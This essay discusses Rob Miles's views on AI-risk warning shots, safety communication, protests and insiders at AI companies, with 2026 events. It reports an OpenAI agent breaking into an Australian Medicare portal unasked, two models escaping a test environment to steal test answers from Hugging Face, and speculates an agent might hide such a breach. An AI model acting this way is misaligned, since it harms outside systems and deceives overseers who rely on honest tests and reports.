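Miles doubted that an incident like this would come at the right time. He said AI systems already do malicious things all the time, but people find this "cute" because the systems are too weak for it to matter. To be truly frightening, a system would have to plan strategically, predict people's responses and find ways around them. It would need the same abilities to take control permanently. Miles therefore thought the gap between a system that frightens enough of the right people and one that does irreversible harm might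 be very narrow, or might not exist.

He compared the demand for a warning shot to a scene in *The Simpsons* in which Marge tells the police chief that someone is trying to kill her. The chief asks to see the knife in her back and adds that it shouldn't be in too deep.

Miles also said a warning might still come. There are many more models, and more varied ones, than he would have predicted in 2010, so there are many chances for one to do something "catastrophically stupid". But he thought this would be the wrong kind of accident, since a useful warning would have to come from a system almost clever enough to cause a catastrophe.

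This seems too strict. Governments don't need to meet a nearly unstoppable system before they regulate weaker ones, and a clumsy accident could still lead to rules on testing or access. How much harm a system can do also depends on what it has access to. A very good hacker that can't manipulate people might do frightening damage and still be unable to take over. The harder problem is that officials might respond to such an accident by fixing the hacked computer without asking why the agent attacked it.

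### The Medicare breach

An incident in Australia ten months after the interview gives some evidence on this. Early on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which drew on documents the government released in November. The government originally dated the breach to 18 July.

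The damage was small. According to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent was not believed to have accessed personal information. His deputy, Richard Marles, called the data "not particularly sensitive". The government closed the portal.

Even so, Australian leaders were unhappy about the breach. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that Albanese described it in a speech at the United Nations. He also complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about how long the company had taken to disclose it. *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (ABC News, 2026) quotes Marles calling the incident "a warning" about developing the technology without safeguards. Marles noticed the alignment problem as well as the weak security.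 He compared the agent to someone climbing a fence that wasn't particularly high, and said he was concerned that nobody had asked it to.

This is evidence against Miles's claim that people find misbehaviour by weak systems cute, because an agent far too weak to take over a country got the attention of its prime minister. It is weaker evidence that such an incident can change policy. The government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and the breach strengthened its case for an AI safety law that it hopes to introduce in 2027. But by early December it had not passed the law, so the breach did not yet qualify as a warning shot.

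The delays also show that people have to notice a warning before they can act on it, a problem Miles didn't raise with Shapira. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, almost two months after it happened, following a review of billions of agent runs. The company then waited until 10 September to email a public tip-off address, where the message sat unread for almost 36 hours, according to Information Age. The prime minister's office didn't hear about it until nine days after the email. Australian security agencies hadn't detected the breach themselves, and a more capable agent might have hidden it from OpenAI as well.

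## What he asks of communicators, protesters and staff at AI companies

Unless an accident makes the danger clear in time, most people will have to learn about it from someone who explains it. Miles has made a career of explaining it, and by 2025 he also had views on what protesters, governments and people inside AI companies should do.

### Why he makes videos

Miles made his case for video to Greenberg in May 2021, arguing that people misreport where they get their ideas. Someone who learned an argument from a video or a string of tweets will often credit the book behind it, because a book sounds more impressive. Miles does this himself and didn't blame others for it, but he thought it made books look more influential than they are. He concluded that YouTube was a neglected way to communicate research, partly because using it means taking "a bit of a status hit". Greenberg knew a successful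 author who believed that most buyers of his books read only a little of them and then discussed them at dinner parties.

Miles also thought people overestimate how much they have to simplify, because many viewers want detail. Pour later praised the channel for going deeper than many introductions, into subjects such as inner misalignment, where a system learns a different goal from the one its designers trained it for.

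In August 2025 Miles told Shapira that the central ideas are not complicated, and that an explainer can leave out a great deal without saying anything false. He credited his skill to a lot of practice answering strangers' questions on Reddit, where he saw which explanations bored people, where they got lost and which questions he could answer in advance.

In 2021 he worried that viewers would understand him and then do nothing. Many enjoyed the videos and might have gone further, but they had no obvious next step, so they went back to their lives with something interesting to talk about. He set up his Discord community partly to give them a next step.

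### From the technology to the people

By 2025 Miles had become "a little bit more political, but small p political". The technical questions still interested him most, but he thought what people did about AI now mattered more. He was planning more videos that take a common argument and explain why it is wrong. He told Shapira that the problem was solvable in principle but that civilization was not on track to solve it. The technical work felt "doable" to him, but getting "a pile of monkeys" to organize themselves to do it seemed a lot harder.

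Miles gave the millennium bug as an example of people responding well. He said nothing happened because engineers took the warnings seriously and fixed the software, though many now remember it as a fuss about nothing. Similarly, he thinks people during the Cold War were right to consider the risk of nuclear war unacceptable, even though those who were certain it would happen were wrong. He named two Soviet officers, Stanislav Petrov and Vasily Arkhipov, as reminders of how close it came.

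If Miles is right, a successful warning will often look like a false alarm afterwards, which makes it hard to judge communicators by what happens. The same reasoning could excuse any failed prediction, so anyone who uses it needs separate evidence that the danger was real. Engineers had that evidence for the millennium bug because they could find the faulty code and test it.

### Half the message

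Miles described a more direct way for a warning to go wrong. Shapira had said that society needed something like a fever, with many more people worried about AI. Miles replied that a higher temperature makes it harder to think clearly and coordinate. He added that many people had already taken in only the half of the message that makes AI exciting, which can happen even if everything they heard was true.

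He offered a thought experiment about this. It is the 1930s, and a nuclear physicist has realized that a chain reaction is possible, that it could power bombs far larger than any before, and that a war fought with them would end civilization. Nobody else knows. Miles asked whom the physicist should tell, and how to tell them without causing what the physicist fears, but he didn't know the answer.

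Shapira pointed out that something like this had happened before. The physicist Leo Szilard feared that Germany would race to build a bomb, so he went to Albert Einstein and they took the matter to the American president. The United States then built one. Shapira and Miles agreed that AI differs in important ways. The United States and China are not at war, so they could make a deal to survive. Also, a superintelligence that nobody can control would be like a nuclear weapon that nobody can aim.

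The thought experiment probably fits Miles's early career better than the present. In the early 2010s few people took advanced AI seriously, and a persuasive video might have given somebody the idea of building it. By 2025 the companies already had the idea, and anyone could see from their products that AI was becoming powerful, so keeping quiet would have prevented much less. A new video was also less likely to teach people only the exciting half, since many already knew it.

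### Calm and loud voices

Shapira thinks discussion of AI risk has a "missing mood". People who believe extinction is likely talk about it in the tone they would use for an interesting paper, and he would like to see some running and screaming.

Miles partly agreed. He was surprised that more people weren't screaming and thought somebody should, but he didn't think it would help if he did. He doesn't generally feel emotions very strongly, and when he had tried to connect with the subject emotionally a couple of years earlier, he had found it "kind of paralyzing". He also thought he would have lost many of his listeners if he had shouted from the start. But he did not want anyone to conclude from his calm that everything was okay.

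Miles compared himself, with some embarrassment, to the captain of the Titanic, and asked whether passengers would refuse to get into the lifeboats because the captain wasn't crying. Shapira answered that airlines seem to train flight attendants to yell during an evacuation. The yelling presumably works because the crew know where the exits are. Miles was much less sure what people should do about AI, so louder warnings might leave them frightened and still unsure what to do.

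Neither man had evidence about which tone persuades more people. Miles hears mostly from viewers who stayed, so he can't easily tell how many others would have acted if he had sounded frightened. He suggested having both kinds of communicator, which would let him disagree with the loud ones when they exaggerated and support them when they didn't. He was harsher about people who hide their beliefs to be taken seriously, calling this "a tremendous cowardice".

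### What the videos achieve

A month after the Shapira interview, Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, tried to measure how much this kind of work achieves per dollar. They used views, video length and the share of a video that people typically watch to estimate how many minutes people spend watching each channel. They multiplied those minutes by scores for how valuable the audience is, how well the message gets across and how closely it matches what the donor wants to say, then divided by the cost. Good channels produced roughly 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar.

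They estimated that Miles's videos drew 31.6 million minutes of viewing at a cost of about $1 million over ten years, or about 32 minutes per dollar before adjustment. Paying YouTube to promote an existing video buys about eight minutes per dollar. Miles hadn't yet replied to their request for data, so they extrapolated his costs from about $300,000 in grants over three years and assumed that viewers watch a third of each video.

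They gave his audience a score of 12, compared with 1 for a random person. If his other two scores are 1, this score raises his figure to about 380 adjusted minutes per dollar. His figure would be about 126 if his audience had the score of 4 that they gave the audience of Rational Animations, a channel Miles narrates for. Much of his apparent advantage therefore depends on their judgment about who watches him.

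Abramovitch explained that judgment in the comments on the post. He had asked about 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched, and all of them named Miles first. Three said they worked in AI safety because of his videos. But Abramovitch met about 46 of the 50 at Mox, a venue in San Francisco, or at a social event called Taco Tuesday, and he acknowledged that this biased the sample toward people interested in AI safety. The answers show that Miles is well known in that circle, but they are much weaker evidence about his typical viewer.

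Trazzi, who interviewed Miles in 2022, objected that people name Miles first because he was the earliest AI safety YouTuber and is one of the few who appear on camera. Trazzi had a stake in the argument, since his own channels had scored badly. In *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, he argued for counting what viewers do instead of how long they watch. In his best example, the small channel Siliconversations posted a video that did little except ask viewers to email their representatives about AI. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, a rate of at least 2.5%. Based on conversations with the people involved, Trazzi believed a Rational Animations video with 1.4 million views had led to far fewer emails.

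As Trazzi also acknowledged, emails are easier to count than career changes, which may take years and may begin with a video that didn't ask viewers to do anything. His example still supports Miles's 2021 worry that viewers had nowhere to go next, and it suggests that a specific request helps.

Neither method accounts for the half-message problem. Abramovitch and Chen allow a negative score for a video that urges people to speed AI up, but they would count a viewer who watched a safety video and then joined the race as a success. To measure that, somebody would have to follow viewers for years and ask what they worked on. The three careers credited to Miles are evidence that his videos can move people into the field, but nobody has counted how many people the videos led to join the race instead.

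### Slogans and a pause

Miles sometimes attends protests but dislikes much about them. He told Shapira that a slogan people can chant "almost has to be not quite true". Shapira offered a counterexample from a recent protest, where the crowd demanded safe AI and, when asked when they wanted it, shouted "Later!" Miles said his own sign would be "mostly footnote". He did think one simple message was true from many points of view: the risk from advanced AI is unacceptably high and society is doing a terrible job of dealing with it. He was puzzled that so few experienced activists had taken this up.

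He thought "Pause AI" was an oversimplification. He wanted to stop progress on superintelligence and on general-purpose agents, especially those that can help with AI research. He thought most other AI, including image and song generators, should keep improving.

Shapira asked Miles whether he would push a button that created an international treaty against developing more capable AGI. Miles said he would, if the treaty had proper enforcement, worked and included a well-defined condition for ending the pause. He wasn't hopeful about getting one. He said people who get hold of a big policy have to twist it only a little to make it useless or harmful. But he thought everyone should at least admit that a working treaty would be good, because a treaty will be impossible if people believe it is.

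Later in 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, published a statement fairly close to Miles's position. CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports that more than 50,000 people signed it, including five Nobel laureates. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that people can do it safely and "strong public buy-in". Like his position, it doesn't restrict most AI, and it sets conditions for ending the ban. But it doesn't say how many scientists make a consensus or what evidence should persuade them, so it probably falls short of the well-defined condition he wanted.

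His own line between acceptable and unacceptable AI would also be hard to write into law. A model that is good at ordinary programming can also help with programming for AI research, and companies would have strong reasons to describe it as a coding tool.

### Whether to join the companies

Miles and Shapira disagreed most about working for AI companies. Miles had recently made a career advice video that encouraged viewers to consider technical safety work and, by Shapira's account, mentioned the safety teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Shapira asked whether people should really work there. Miles asked in return whether everyone who understood the danger should stay out of the companies, where they could affect what happened.

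Shapira would rather lobby to stop the companies' work than have safety researchers join it. He accuses the companies of "tractability washing", meaning that hiring a safety team suggests alignment is an ordinary problem that good researchers will probably solve in time. If they probably won't, he thinks the discussion should be about stopping, and that having a safety team helps a company avoid that discussion. He cited the "superalignment" team, which OpenAI set up in 2023 because it didn't know how to align a superintelligence. OpenAI carried on with its work after the program failed.

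Miles replied that people could work inside the companies and campaign outside them at the same time. Aligning systems short of superintelligence seemed fairly tractable to him, but he was much less sure about aligning superintelligence itself. He expected the companies' culture to get worse if everyone with sensible views refused to join.

He wanted staff at AI companies to go to lunch every day, be pleasant to work with, and tell colleagues openly that nobody is close to knowing how to align a superintelligence and that the company should probably stop. He also wanted them to blow the whistle when necessary. He was disappointed in people who had left companies "under a cloud" and kept quiet. He thought some should break their non-disclosure agreements and let the company sue, since a court case could make documents public, and he suggested a fund to pay their legal fees.

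Shapira objected that nobody at these companies has the job of saying that the whole project is reckless. Miles answered that some engineers do have the job of saying a bridge will collapse, and that AI companies' lack of an equivalent was "a damning indictment of the whole industry". This is a fair criticism, but it also supports Shapira's objection, because a junior researcher can't fill that role by speaking candidly at lunch.

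### What insiders did in 2026

Events in 2026 partly tested this argument. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

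A week after that disclosure, on 28 July, employees of several AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It warned of "a real risk" that automated AI research would outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, and asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to slow development. It did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

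By the next day 1,224 people had signed. Mowshowitz (2026) reported an early count in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, with signatories making up about 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Some wrote comments that went well beyond the letter. Leo Gao of OpenAI described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". A Google DeepMind employee came very close to what Miles wanted insiders to say, writing that researchers could test whether an AI system behaves well but not whether it will keep doing so when it matters.

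Signing may not have taken much courage at Anthropic or OpenAI, because both companies endorsed the letter. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories (24%) withheld their names, according to *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list from the first day.

Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, criticized the letter for almost the same reason that Shapira criticizes safety teams. The letter said society might need time to "develop security measures" and "strengthen oversight", which Soares thought would leave readers feeling that normal techniques could handle the problem. He wanted it to say that society might need the option to stop. Mowshowitz preferred Soares's wording but thought "stop" would have lost many signatures. The letter supports Miles's belief that worried insiders can speak together in public, though they had to soften their message.

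Miles had also told Shapira that Anthropic could do enormous good by telling governments that it felt it had to compete, but that it would be better if no company were moving toward superintelligence. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took a position partly in line with this. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) warned that commercial incentives could produce a race to the bottom and said that companies must improve their models more slowly. But it also argued that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments.

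*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed in November with principles for legislation. They include required risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies with employee-like access, and government power to block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait would cover the kind of AI that worried Miles most, systems that speed up AI research. But Amodei opposes a general pause, and a fixed wait would end whether or not anyone had solved alignment.

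The political commentator Dave Karpf agreed with Amodei about the race but not about who should control it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He added in his newsletter that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. He also rejected Amodei's comparison of METR's monitoring of Anthropic to bank supervision, because bank regulators are backed by serious government penalties. The November proposals partly address this objection, since they would give the government power over training, but Congress would first have to pass them.

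Mowshowitz (2026) had a different complaint in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He thought Amodei asserted, without really arguing for it, that AI would turn out well if everyone did their jobs. That is close to what Shapira means by tractability washing, and the claim came from a company whose leaders openly admit the danger.

The letter and the essays barely cover the hardest part of Miles's advice, speaking out when an employer objects. Suppose a safety researcher warned an outside evaluator such as METR about a model, and the company considered the details confidential. The company would have written the rules on what its staff may tell outsiders and could fire the researcher for breaking them. Other people might never learn enough to judge whether the rule was reasonable.

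Miles wanted a legal fund because he expected staff to face consequences for speaking candidly. But he also wanted candid staff to stay at the company and influence their colleagues, which a researcher fired for talking to outsiders can no longer do.
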